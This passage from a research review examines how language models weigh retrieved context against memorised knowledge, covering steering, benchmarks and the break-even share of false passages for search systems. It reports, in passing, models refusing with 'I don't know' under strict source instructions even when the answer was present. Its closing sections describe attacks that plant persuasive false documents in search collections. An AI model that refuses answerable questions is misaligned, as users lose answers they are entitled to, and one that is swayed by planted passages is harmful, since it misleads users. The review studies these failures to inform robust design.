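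In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this method, PH3, on four open models using NQ-Swap, a dataset that replaces the right name in a passage with a wrong one. PH3 increased the share of answers from memory by 28.7 points in Gemma-2-9B but by only 1.3 in Qwen3-8B. When used to favour the context, it increased the share of answers from the context by 1.7 to 14.8 points. The heads affect whether a model answers from memory or context, but how much depends heavily on the model.

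Other researchers have looked for a single direction in the residual stream that controls whether a model answers from memory or from context. A direction is a list of numbers that researchers can add to the model's vector or subtract from it. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder et al., 2025) describes one. In the same comparison on NQ-Swap, its method increased remembered answers by 4.3 to 25.8 points and context answers by 2.9 to 9.4 points.

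Lou and colleagues, whose paper appeared in October 2026, then asked whether one direction would work across different kinds of conflict. They found it in four steps:

1. They collected questions that a model answered correctly on its own, including in four rewordings, but answered wrongly when given a false passage. For example, a prompt might say that the capital of France is Lyon and then ask for the capital.
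2. They recorded the model's vector at the last position of the prompt, with and without the passage, and averaged each set.
3. They chose the layer where the two averages pointed in the most different directions, leaving out the final layer if the difference there merely reflected the chosen answer.
4. They subtracted the average with the passage from the average without it.

Adding the resulting vector at that one layer and position should make the model rely more on its memory, and subtracting it should make the model rely more on the context. The table gives the percentage of NQ-Swap responses that contained only the remembered answer or only the context's answer.

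| Model | Remembered answer: unchanged model | Remembered answer: steered to memory | Context's answer: unchanged model | Context's answer: steered to context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7 | 56.8 | 49.4 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5 | 54.6 | 36.7 | 56.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8 | 80.9 | 52.6 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.2 | 59.0 | 45.8 | 60.2 |

A control direction based on a random split had almost no effect, so the gains depended on the direction used. Strengthening the false context worked against the steering, as expected under the margin account. The unchanged Llama model gave the context's answer 49.4% of the time with the weakest context that Lou and colleagues tried and 73.5% with the strongest. Steering towards memory still helped with the strongest context, but the model gave the remembered answer 47.9% of the time, down from 56.8% with the weakest.

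The direction also worked on other datasets, but the size of the effect varied widely. With a direction learned only from NQ-Swap, Llama's remembered answers rose from 15.8% to 83.9% on one dataset of false passages and from 35.7% to 38.9% on another. Steering towards the context raised Llama's score from 62% to 82% on RGB, a retrieval test with deliberately false documents, where success meant using them. On CRAG, which has more realistic retrieved pages, its score rose only from 23.7% to 25.8%.

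Lou and colleagues interpret the direction as a preference between sources, not just a general sensitivity to context. Their controls give this interpretation mixed support. They built a second direction from prompts with irrelevant passages, which don't conflict with the model's memory. Across four datasets, this second direction produced 48% to 82% of the original direction's increase in remembered answers. Much of the effect of steering towards memory may therefore come from making the model behave as if it had no passage. The controls support the interpretation better for steering towards the context, where the second direction produced a much smaller share of the effect on three of the four datasets.

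Steering towards memory also lowered accuracy when there was no conflict, to between 80.8% and 98.0% on questions that the unchanged model always answered correctly without a passage. A direction that only switched the model from context to memory shouldn't affect these questions. Lou and colleagues describe the direction as a useful control but not a complete mechanism.

### What happened when researchers replaced neurons?

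Li and colleagues tried to find the neurons (single numbers within a feed-forward network) that make false examples persuasive. They used the base version of Qwen3-4B and one question from each of 695 false theories. For each question, they compared the full prompt with one that kept the theory but left out the worked examples.

They used 486 theories to find neurons that became more active when the examples were present and that raised the score of the false answer. They tested these neurons on the other 209 theories. For each full prompt, they replaced the neurons' activations with those from the prompt without examples and changed nothing else. They measured the change in the real answer's logit minus the false answer's logit, at the first point where the two answers differed.

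| Neurons replaced | Change towards the real answer | Range for random neurons from the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.024 | −0.005 to +0.006 |
| 20 | +0.047 | +0.001 to +0.012 |
| 50 | +0.069 | −0.020 to +0.011 |

The change grew with the number of neurons and exceeded every control, but it was tiny. If a model were evenly split between the two answers, the largest change, 0.069, would raise the real answer's probability from 50% to about 51.7%. The reported standard error is 0.035, about half the largest change and more than the smallest. Even the highest-ranked neuron's activation moved in its usual direction in only about 60% of cases.

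The most influential neurons were mostly in the last three layers, 33 to 35, which Li and colleagues call a "partially concentrated" pathway. But they searched only layers 24 to 35, where a neuron's effect on the output is easier to interpret, so earlier layers could also contain important neurons. They also caution that the comparison might reflect the length and format of the examples, and that the neurons may not be specific to learning from context. The experiment shows that some late neurons contribute slightly to following false examples, but it doesn't identify the main cause. The result also may not apply to ordinary retrieved passages, which have no worked examples.

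### Three regimes

The same model can follow nearly every false claim in one experiment and resist many in another. Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, argues that such results conflict because the experiments put models in three different situations, or regimes:

- **A document alone.** The model receives a document and a question. The quality of the document, such as how coherent it is, matters most.
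- **Open competition.** The model's own answer and a contradicting document are both in play. How well the model learned the fact matters most.
- **An instruction about sources.** The prompt tells the model to use either the document or its own knowledge. The instruction matters most.

Jeripity Venkata tested these ideas on five models, three of them proprietary, using 450 PopQA questions about subjects with varying Wikipedia page views. Each false document was a single sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. In the open-competition test, the model first answered the question, then received a message that a new source disagreed. The table shows how often the models gave the false answer, in percent. The last column covers a separate set of 100 questions, for which the prompt also included a warning that the document might contain errors.

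| Model | Weights | Document alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Proprietary | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Proprietary | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Proprietary | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Open | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

The high rates in the first column imply a great deal of over-reliance, though they don't measure it directly, because the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a document. GPT-5.5 answered 62.0% correctly without a document, but it followed the false sentence on all but 1.6% of the questions. Even if it had answered all of that 1.6% correctly without a document, it gave up more than 97% of its correct answers when shown the false sentence.

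Fame reduced false answers much more in open competition. Claude gave the false answer for 95.3% of the least-viewed subjects and 71.7% of the most-viewed ones, compared with 100% and 98.7% when it saw the document alone. Jeripity Venkata takes this as evidence that the first two regimes work differently. But if a model follows almost every false sentence, fame can have little measurable effect. The margin account would predict the same pattern if the context's advantage were too large for memory to overcome.

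The open-competition test also places the model's own answer in the prompt, where attention can copy it, so the resistance might come partly from copying and not just from stronger recall. But copying can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time when the same message merely told it what it had said earlier. DeepSeek's low figure needs a different qualification, because the model gave neither answer in about a quarter of these cases.

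The framework explains little by itself because the three regimes describe experimental designs, not processes inside a model. The claim about document quality also relies on older studies that used different documents, since Jeripity Venkata didn't vary coherence in his own test.

### Facts that change

DynamicQA, a dataset from Augenstein's group, contains facts that never change, facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. Augenstein reports that altered contexts tended to shift language models most easily on the unchanging facts. A sensible reader, by contrast, would more readily accept a correction to a changeable fact, such as who is prime minister, than to a permanent one, such as where somebody was born. A fact's changeability predicted the models' resistance more consistently than its popularity did.

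Persuasion has a modest negative correlation with both changeability and popularity. Jeripity Venkata gives the correlations in DynamicQA as −0.27 for changeability and −0.10 for popularity, so the two factors account for about 7% and 1% of the variation in persuasion. The measure of persuasion may also explain part of the result, because it records how far the context shifts the meaning of a model's possible answers. If a model already spreads its probability over several past prime ministers, a passage naming one of them may cause a smaller shift, even if the model ends up giving that name.

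Jeripity Venkata found no such effect on PopQA. He estimated changeability by the number of edits to a subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The edit count predicted nothing once he accounted for popularity, which remained a strong predictor. This is a weak test of the earlier finding because most PopQA questions ask about permanent facts, such as a film's director, and the edit count covers the subject's whole entry rather than the fact in question.

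The Duke models' poor resistance on FreshQA's changeable facts also seems to be evidence against the earlier finding, but FreshQA differs from the other datasets in difficulty and in how the researchers scored it. Changeability is therefore a promising predictor, but it has no established explanation and little support outside DynamicQA.

### What these experiments can say about proprietary models

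Outsiders can't repeat the attention-head, steering-direction and neuron experiments on GPT-5.5 or Claude, so they can only check whether these models behave as the account predicts. Some proprietary models do. In open competition, Claude and GPT-5.5 resisted false claims more often when the subject was famous, and in ClashEval, GPT-4o resisted them more often when it was confident. These results are consistent with a competition between context and memory, but other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour.

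The Three Regimes results also fit the Duke study, in which a revised prompt helped a proprietary model more than an open one. When told to use their own knowledge, the proprietary models in Three Regimes gave the false answer at most 12% of the time, compared with at least 50% for the two open models. Jeripity Venkata suggests that instruction tuning makes proprietary models better at both following and ignoring documents on request. Testing this would require the developers' training data, and his comparison includes only two open models.

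The internal results are an even less certain guide to the strength of any effect. Lou and colleagues' steering method increased remembered answers by 48 points in Gemma-2-9B and by 8 in Qwen3-8B, although both are open models of similar size. An outsider could not have predicted one result from the other, let alone the result for a proprietary model whose size and training are secret.

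## When should a model follow the context, and does it ever follow too little?

Most of the tests described so far count repeating a false claim from the context as a mistake. Other researchers run very similar tests and count the same response as a success, because they want the model to follow the text it receives. Models also sometimes rely too little on context, either keeping a wrong answer when the context contains the right one or answering from memory without looking for context that would have corrected them.

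### Three views of the right behaviour

One view is that the model should follow the context. Someone who asks how much notice a contract requires wants the number in that contract, even if most contracts give a different one. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) adds that what a model learned in training may be out of date, unreliable or poorly suited to the task. A user may even want the model to accept something false, for a story or a hypothetical. If the model replaces the document's answer with its own without saying so, the user may not notice, because the answer appears to come from the document. Kortukov and colleagues make this argument for trusted documents. It is much weaker when nobody has checked the documents.

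A second view is that the model should give the most accurate answer, whichever source it comes from. The Duke researchers' measure, situated faithfulness, is based on this view. The view is most convincing when a person asks a plain factual question and a search program picks the passages. The person didn't choose those passages, may never see them and has no reason to want their errors in the answer. But a model often can't tell an error from new information, for example when a recent document gives a surprising figure.

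In *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue for a third view, that the right behaviour depends on what the user asked for. One person checking a medical claim may want an answer drawn only from peer-reviewed studies, while another may want to know what the model has learned. Under this view, a model can follow the text of a contract or a hypothetical without having to treat every web page as true. But many requests don't mention sources, so a developer still has to choose a default.

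The provider's wishes matter as well as the user's. Kortukov and colleagues point out that companies offering a model often want some things, such as its safety policies, to stay fixed whatever the prompt contains. A model can rely on a document for facts without letting it change those policies.

### The same answer as a success and a failure

FaithEval, a test from Ming et al., shows how much the choice of view matters. The researchers, from Salesforce and the University of Texas at Austin, tested 18 models available by September 2024. Every prompt told the model to answer "using only the information provided in the context." The test has three tasks:

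- **Unanswerable context (about 2,400 questions).** The text leaves out the fact the model needs. One question asks whether carpooling or public transit was more common among Dallas commuters in 2009, but the text gives figures for 2015. The model should answer "unknown".
- **Inconsistent context (about 1,500 questions).** Two documents disagree. One names the tiger in *Life of Pi* as Richard Parker and the other as William Shakespeare. The model should answer "conflict".
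- **Counterfactual context (about 1,000 questions).** An invented text supports a wrong answer to a school science question. One question asks why a tree branch floats on water, and the text describes wood as magnetic. The model should choose "wood is magnetic".

The table gives accuracy in percent on the first two tasks. The last two columns rank the 18 models on the science questions, first with no text and then with counterfactual text.

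| Model | Weights | Unanswerable | Inconsistent | Rank, no text | Rank, counterfactual text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Proprietary | 62.1 | 94.4 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | Proprietary | 59.7 | 93.2 | 1 | 17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Proprietary | 46.8 | 85.5 | 2 | 18 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Open | 54.6 | 24.9 | 9 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Open | 47.9 | 56.3 | 4 | 15 |
| Phi-3-mini | Open | 6.3 | 2.6 | 8 | 1 |

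Proprietary models were much better than open models at reporting that two documents disagreed, which fits their lead in the later tests that mixed true and false text. They had no clear lead at admitting that an answer was missing. Gemma-2-27B did this better than GPT-4 Turbo, and even the best model gave some other answer more than a third of the time.

The views clash on the counterfactual task. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly with no text, but when given a false text, it chose the answer the text supported only 47.5% of the time. Ming et al. treat this as a serious lack of faithfulness. The Duke researchers would have marked "wood is buoyant" as right and "wood is magnetic" as wrong, so a model with a perfect score on Ming et al.'s task would have scored 0% with false contexts in the Duke study.

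The two published rankings have a correlation of about −0.44 across all 18 models, so models that scored higher on science knowledge tended to score lower when given the false text. Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion weights, rose from eighth to first, and Mistral-7B rose from last to third. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was near the top of both rankings, which suggests that a model able to recall a fact can still set it aside when the prompt requires it.

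Because the prompt was so explicit, GPT-4o's failures count against it on two of the three views. It neither followed the context nor did what the user asked. But some of the texts may have been less clear than the scores suggest. The one about wood describes old experiments with magnets at length and barely connects them with floating, so a careful reader might decide it doesn't explain why a branch floats. People scored 95% on a held-out part of the test, so most of the texts were probably clear enough.

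GPT-4o resisted false text in FaithEval but readily followed it in the Duke study, even though the Duke instruction to use the document was weaker. The most likely reason is that FaithEval's false claims contradict basic science, as models in ClashEval adopted a claim less often the further it was from the truth. The worked examples in the Duke prompt may also have encouraged copying.

### Telling the model which source to use

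If the right behaviour depends on the request, a good model should change its behaviour when the request changes. Wu and colleagues tested this by asking the same questions under three instructions:

- **Context-exclusive.** Answer only from the retrieved text, and say "I don't know" if it doesn't help.
- **Context-first.** Use the retrieved text, and fall back on memory if none of it is relevant.
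- **Memory-first.** Use memory, and turn to the text only when unsure.

The researchers combined each instruction with context that either agreed with the model's memory, contradicted it, or had nothing to do with the question. Each prompt contained at most one relevant passage, which they placed at a random position among up to 999 others. They tested four open models, two from Llama 3.1 and two from Qwen2.5.

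No model got more than 50% on the overall score, and Llama-3.1-8B came close to zero in places. A question counted only if the model handled all nine combinations correctly, so a model that got each combination right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would score 39% (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39). The low scores show that these models didn't switch reliably between sources on request, but not that they usually ignored the instruction.

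Telling a model to use only the context raised accuracy by up to 23 points when the context differed from the model's memory, but lowered it by up to 17 points when the right passage was present and agreed with what the model already knew.

Many of those lost answers became refusals. Wu and colleagues examined samples of questions that a model answered correctly under a looser instruction but wrongly under the context-exclusive one, even though the right passage was in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B said "I don't know" in 52% to 70% of these cases, depending on the dataset, and Qwen2.5-72B in 95% to 98%. The instruction stopped the models from filling gaps with their own knowledge, but it also made them refuse to answer when they failed to find the right passage in the prompt.

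The same instruction also affected the two families differently. In one dataset, when the context contradicted memory, moving to the context-exclusive instruction lowered the Llama models' scores by up to 10.2 points and raised the Qwen models' scores by nearly 20. A prompt that makes one open model follow its documents more faithfully may therefore make another follow them less faithfully. The study included no proprietary models, so it can't show whether they switch more reliably.

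### Models that kept their own answers

Early researchers worried more about models that ignored their context. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) found that models relied too much on what they had memorised. The researchers took questions whose answer was a person, place, organisation, date or number, and replaced every mention of that answer in the passage with something else. In one passage, they replaced Saint Peter, as guardian of the gates of heaven, with the British fashion designer Mary Quant. According to Kortukov and colleagues, the models kept their original answers in up to 20% of cases on one dataset and up to 75% on another, which contained questions about news articles.

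Much of the apparent conflict between this result and the Duke result comes from how answers are scored. The model that still answers "Saint Peter" gives the traditional answer instead of the passage's, which the Duke researchers would have counted as a success. A clearer case of relying too little on context is when a model keeps a wrong answer even though the passage is right.

Later studies also found that models had less of this tendency to ignore retrieved text. *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (2024) describes work from 2022 in which models given several passages by a good search system relied almost entirely on those passages. Incoherent passages like the one about Mary Quant may also have exaggerated the tendency in earlier models, since Xie and colleagues found that models follow false text more readily when it is coherent.

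Kortukov and colleagues tested the clearer case with real documents. They asked each model questions without context and kept only those that it got wrong and where the passage contradicted its answer. They then asked again with the passage, which always contained the right answer. For example, a model might answer that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, and then be given a biography in which he caught cholera.

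Across six datasets, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B kept their original wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. On average, Llama-2-7B and Mixtral switched to the right answer about 77% of the time and to a different wrong answer about 21% of the time. Misreading the passage was therefore roughly ten times as common as repeating the answer from memory.

These conditions made it easy to follow the context. Each prompt had one relevant passage, and the researchers chose the prompt wording that gave the best accuracy with passages. The models' wrong answers may also have been low-confidence guesses, which ClashEval's results suggest are easier to displace. The study is good evidence that a model will accept a correction from a single trusted document, but weaker evidence that it will accept one from many search results.

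Kortukov and colleagues found that models kept their old answer more often in one situation, when that answer also appeared in the passage. For example, a model that had wrongly answered that Beyoncé headlined the 2016 Super Bowl halftime show was given an article saying that Coldplay headlined it, with Beyoncé as a guest. For Llama-2-7B, the old wrong answer appeared in the passage in 32% to 88% of the cases where the model kept it, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 28% of all cases.

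To test whether the old answer's presence was the cause, the researchers added it to prompts after the words "Unrelated text". On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, this raised the rate at which Llama-2-7B kept its error from 1.4% to 12.5%. Some of that increase may be copying, because the added words came immediately before the question. But hiding the old answer where it already appeared in a passage lowered the rate, which fell from 3.4% to 1.6% for Mixtral on one dataset. A true document can therefore fail to correct a model partly because it mentions the model's old answer.

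### When the context is an answer key

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers against an answer key. The key is a kind of context, and the grader has unusually strong reason to follow it, because its only task is to check whether two answers match. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested how 13 graders behaved when the key contradicted their own knowledge.

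The researchers replaced each correct answer in the key with a wrong one. For a question about a goalkeeper, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with either Joyce John II, a name picked at random from the dataset, or Jens Lehmann, a plausible one. Each grader then marked two responses, one that matched the original key and one that matched the altered key.

With the altered key, a grader that always follows the key scores 100%, one that rejects every response scores 50%, and one that relies entirely on its own correct knowledge scores 0%. The table gives results in percent for SciQ, a set of science questions on which most graders did worst. The "original key" column comes from the comparison with random changes.

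| Grader | Weights | Original key | Key changed at random | Key changed plausibly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Proprietary | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.1 |
| GPT-4o | Proprietary | 98.5 | 49.8 | 77.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | Open | 99.0 | 85.2 | 95.7 |
| Qwen-3-30B | Open | 98.6 | 49.3 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Open | 96.0 | 36.2 | 78.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Open | 92.7 | 35.1 | 69.1 |

GPT-4o and the ordinary Qwen-3-30B did about as well as a grader that rejected everything. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B did worse, so they must also have accepted some responses that contradicted the key. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. Newer or reasoning models did better here than the rest, and each group includes at least one proprietary and one open model.

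On questions that a grader had itself answered wrongly, Lee and colleagues then replaced the key with the grader's wrong answer. Almost all of the loss disappeared, which shows that the graders understood the task and failed mainly when the key contradicted what they had learned. They failed more often when the altered key named a famous person and less often on facts that change quickly. Augenstein reported the opposite pattern for changeable facts in DynamicQA.

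Step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects on GPT-4o. On SciQ, it increased the loss caused by randomly changed answer keys from 48.7 to 66.2 points, but reduced the loss caused by plausible ones from 22.0 to 17.8. More reasoning may give a model more chance to notice that the key is absurd and grade from its own knowledge instead.

One could defend the graders in the random cases. If a key gives an unknown name as the answer to a question about a famous goalkeeper, somebody has probably made a mistake, and a human marker might stop and ask. The graders could only return "correct" or "incorrect", so they could not report a problem. This defence is weaker for the plausible changes, which also caused GPT-4o to lose 8 to 22 points across the four datasets.

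### Answering without looking for context

A model with a search tool can also rely on its memory by not searching. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) gave eight models requests with an obvious but outdated answer. One request asks for veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword to a book about flaws in early programming languages. The request doesn't mention Tony Hoare, who died in March 2026, but a model relying only on its training is likely to suggest him.

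The researchers kept a request only if the model suggested the person all three times they asked it with search off. If the model then left the person out with search on, search was probably the reason. They also asked each model directly whether the person was alive.

Models almost always found the news when asked directly. Accuracy was a median of 27.5 points lower on the recommendation requests, with each company's own search tool and a high reasoning setting. The table shows the percentage of valid recommendations for five models on the same 200 requests involving a recent death, this time with a shared search tool.

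| Model | Weights | Low reasoning setting | High reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Proprietary | 26.0 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Proprietary | 35.5 | 72.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | Open | 60.0 | 82.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | 65.0 | 81.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 78.5 | 79.0 |

The open models led at the low setting largely because they searched more often. GPT-5.4 ran no search on 58.5% of these requests and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 56.5%, compared with at most 30% for the open models. When Gemini did search, it answered 80.5% correctly, about as well as the open models did. At the high setting, GPT-5.4 searched on 97.5% of the requests and became the most accurate of the five.

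The prompt included the current date, the end date of the model's training data, and an instruction to search before answering anything that might be time-sensitive. The models that didn't search evidently didn't treat a request for a foreword writer as time-sensitive. They did better when a person had left an official post, perhaps because it is more obvious that the answer could have changed when the request is for a serving mayor.

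Phukan and colleagues sorted the errors by cause. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the model had run no relevant search in at least three-quarters of the errors about deaths, which is a different failure from ignoring a passage. Errors in which the model had found the news and still recommended the person were much less common. Like the real-document results, this suggests that current models usually accept a true correction once they have it.

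### How one model can make both mistakes

GPT-4o followed false Reddit posts on most of the questions it could answer unaided, yet on SciQ it failed to follow an answer key about half the time. The margin account from the previous section, which weighs memory's preference against the context's, can explain why the same model follows one text too much and another too little. Memory has a strong preference on a school science fact, and a bare random name in an answer key gives the context only a weak one, so the model answers from memory. On a less familiar fact, memory's preference is weaker, and a believable Reddit post with supporting detail can outweigh it. The wording of the task could also change w, the share of trust given to memory.

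The same account explains why reducing one error can increase the other. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, raising w from 0.5 to 0.7 made the model keep "Canberra" instead of following the false passage. If the passage had been true and the memory wrong, the same change would have caused an error, because the margin formula does not depend on which source is right.

Whether such a change is worth making depends on how often the context is right when the two disagree. Call that share p, and assume that one of the two sources is always right. Suppose a new prompt makes the model keep its memory in an extra share a of the conflicts where memory is right, and an extra share b of those where the context is right. The change in the share of conflicts answered correctly is

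(1 − p) × a − p × b

If the context is right in 80% of conflicts, the new prompt helps only when a is more than four times b. A prompt that corrects 30% of the cases where memory is right (a = 0.3) and spoils 10% of the others (b = 0.1) would lose a net two correct answers in every 100 conflicts (0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.1 = −0.02). With equal numbers of true and false passages, as in the Duke test, the same prompt would gain ten.

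Ming et al. found that telling models to answer "conflict" if the documents disagreed made them slightly less accurate on ordinary documents that didn't. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%, although the instruction does make models more likely to report real conflicts.

Changing a model's internal parts may not avoid the problem. *Memory vs. Context?* cites a finding that attention heads which promote the context's answer can switch to promoting the remembered one, or vice versa, when the degree of conflict between context and memory changes slightly. Weakening a "context head" to prevent over-reliance could therefore have a different effect on another kind of question.

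The trade-off differs between models, as the gap between Claude Opus and GPT-4o in ClashEval showed. A model can resist false documents and still accept true corrections only if something in its memory or the passage indicates which of the two is correct, such as higher confidence in facts it has learned correctly. Making it rely less on all context would not achieve both.

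## What does this mean for systems that search before they answer?

A model that readily follows false passages can still be more accurate with search than without it, as long as the search rarely returns such passages. How rare they must be depends mainly on how accurate the model is without search, because a more accurate model gains less from true passages and has more right answers that false passages could change to wrong ones.

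### How many wrong passages can a system afford?

Suppose a system gives the model one passage per question, and a share s of those passages support a wrong answer. Let T be the model's accuracy given true contexts, F its accuracy given false contexts and C its closed-book accuracy. The system's accuracy is then

(1 − s) × T + s × F

As s rises from 0 to 1, accuracy falls in a straight line from T to F. Search stops helping at the point where accuracy has fallen to C, which the model could have reached with no passages at all. Setting the expression equal to C and solving for s gives the break-even share:

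s = (T − C) ÷ (T − F)

On TriviaQA, the easy general-knowledge questions in the Duke study, GPT-4o scored 96.0% with true contexts, 23.3% with false ones and 90.7% with none. Its break-even share of false contexts is the 5.3-point gain from true contexts divided by the 72.7-point gap between true and false ones, or about 7%. Above that share, GPT-4o would do better with search switched off.

A true passage raises GPT-4o's accuracy on these questions by 5.3 points and a false one lowers it by 67.4 points, so one false passage cancels the benefit of nearly 13 true ones. For Llama-3-8B, which answers fewer of them correctly without retrieved text, one false passage cancels the benefit of only about two true ones.

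The earlier estimates of 28% to 54% came from averages over all six datasets, and the table gives the break-even share for each dataset. These shares are calculated from the scores that Huang and colleagues published for three models from 2024, and do not appear in their study.

| Dataset | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7% | 17% | 31% |
| RedditQA | 13% | 18% | 16% |
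| PopQA | 19% | 47% | 66% |
| NaturalQA | 29% | 34% | 59% |
| FreshQA | 35% | 46% | 66% |
| ClashEval | 76% | 89% | 89% |

In every dataset, GPT-4o answered the most questions correctly without retrieval and had the lowest break-even share, the share of wrong passages at which retrieval stops improving accuracy. The other two models mostly follow the same pattern. On RedditQA, however, Llama-3-8B answered fewer questions correctly without retrieval than GPT-4o mini but had a slightly lower break-even share, because it gained less from true passages.

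The pattern is easiest to understand for a model that always copies the retrieved text. Its accuracy is 100% with true contexts and 0% with false ones, so its break-even share is 1 − C, which is its closed-book error rate. Search improves its accuracy only if the passages are wrong less often than the model is on its own. The Duke models came close to always copying, and on TriviaQA their break-even shares are within about two points of their closed-book error rates. A model that could always tell true passages from false ones would never lose accuracy through search, however many passages were false.

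The break-even share also varies a lot for a single model. GPT-4o's is about ten times as high on ClashEval's specialised questions as on TriviaQA, so a single figure for a whole product would hide the cases where search does harm. For an office assistant answering questions about its firm's parental leave, closed-book accuracy is close to zero, so the break-even share is close to 100%. Almost any search would be better than none, though the answers might still be wrong too often to be useful.

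These shares, like the earlier estimates, are based on the assumption that wrong passages are spread evenly over the questions. If they all fell on questions the model couldn't answer anyway, it wouldn't lose any correct answers. Search probably returns worse passages about obscure subjects, which models also know less about, so a real system may tolerate more wrong passages than the table suggests.

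The calculation also assumes that every passage supports some answer, that false passages are as persuasive as those in the Duke study, and that the system uses the same plain prompt. A prompt that helped the model keep more of its correct answers would raise the break-even share. The formula weights all errors equally and leaves out other benefits of search, such as a source the user can check.

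The 7% figure is also imprecise. With true contexts, GPT-4o answered only 16 more of the 300 TriviaQA questions correctly than it did with no context. If it had answered eight more correctly with no context, its break-even share would have been about 4%.

### Newer models and real health pages

Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, took the same three measurements on newer models. They used 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments and 27 about other remedies, such as duct tape for warts, all from TREC, a long-running series of tests for search systems. Human assessors had already labelled web pages for each question as helpful or harmful, based largely on whether the page agreed with the medical evidence.

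The researchers gave each model one page at a time and used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to judge whether the response took the correct position. The table shows accuracy in percent on the 27 general health questions in their original, neutral wording. The last column shows the result of applying the break-even formula to those scores.

| Model | Weights | No page | Helpful page | Harmful page | Break-even share |
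|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Proprietary | 88.9 | 98.2 | 37.7 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | Proprietary | 81.6 | 98.7 | 43.4 | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Proprietary | 70.4 | 97.4 | 36.0 | 44 |
| Llama-3-8B | Open | 81.6 | 93.9 | 38.3 | 22 |
| Phi-4 | Open | 66.7 | 96.5 | 34.8 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Open | 63.0 | 92.6 | 33.7 | 50 |

GPT-4.1 did best without a page and again had the lowest break-even share. But that share doesn't depend only on how well a model does without a page. Although GPT-5 and Llama-3-8B did equally well without one, GPT-5 could receive a larger share of harmful pages before retrieval stopped helping, because it gained more from helpful pages and lost slightly less to harmful ones.

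These break-even shares are rough. GPT-4.1's would have been 9% if it had answered one more question correctly without a page, and 22% if it had answered one fewer. The averages also aren't exactly comparable, because a question with ten pages counts ten times in the scores with pages but only once in the score without.

The results were different for the COVID-19 questions. GPT-5 still scored 80.2% with harmful pages, only six points below its score with no page, which puts its break-even share at about 58%. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained their models especially hard against misinformation about COVID-19. That is plausible, but the source of the pages may also have contributed, because the pages for these questions came from news sites and those for the other questions came from the wider web. Phi-4 did slightly worse on the COVID-19 questions with helpful pages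 (93.3%) than with none (95.3%), so search would not have helped it even if every page had been right.

More persuasive false documents lower the break-even share. The test included articles that a language model had written from scratch to argue for the wrong answer. These cut GPT-5's accuracy on the general health questions to 2.6%, which would lower its break-even share from 31% to 18%. People can also plant false documents in a collection, and Amirshahi and colleagues review several attacks in which such documents ranked high in the search results and changed the answer.

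The benefit of search also depends on how the user words the question. In one version, the user sided with the wrong answer, for example by saying that a doctor had recommended a treatment that doesn't work. GPT-4.1's accuracy without a page then fell from 88.9% to 66.7%, but a helpful page raised it to 93.0%. Its break-even share rose to about 44%, so search helps more when the user starts with a mistaken belief.

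### What happens with ordinary search results?

In both studies, researchers chose each passage because it supported one side. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, instead ran a search and gave 11 open and proprietary models whatever it returned. They split Wikipedia into 20 million passages and used two search methods, one matching words and the other comparing vectors, to find between 5 and 100 passages for each of 1,500 questions.

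Cao and colleagues' main measure, the no-degradation rate, is the share of cases in which a model does at least as well with retrieved passages as without them. Every model scored above 80%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. Most models also became more accurate as the number of passages grew. They conclude that developers can usually add search without worrying much about whether it will help.

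These results are compatible with the Duke study, because Wikipedia contains few passages as wrong as the ones Huang and colleagues used. The no-degradation rate is also lenient, because a question that a model gets wrong both with and without passages counts as no degradation. A model that never gave a right answer would therefore score 100%.

Mistral-Large had a fairly high score but lost its right answer on about 14% of all the questions. If it had known 60% of the answers without passages (a hypothetical figure), it would have lost nearly a quarter of them. Mistral-Large was more accurate than o3-mini without passages but less accurate with them. Its own accuracy also fell when it was given passages.

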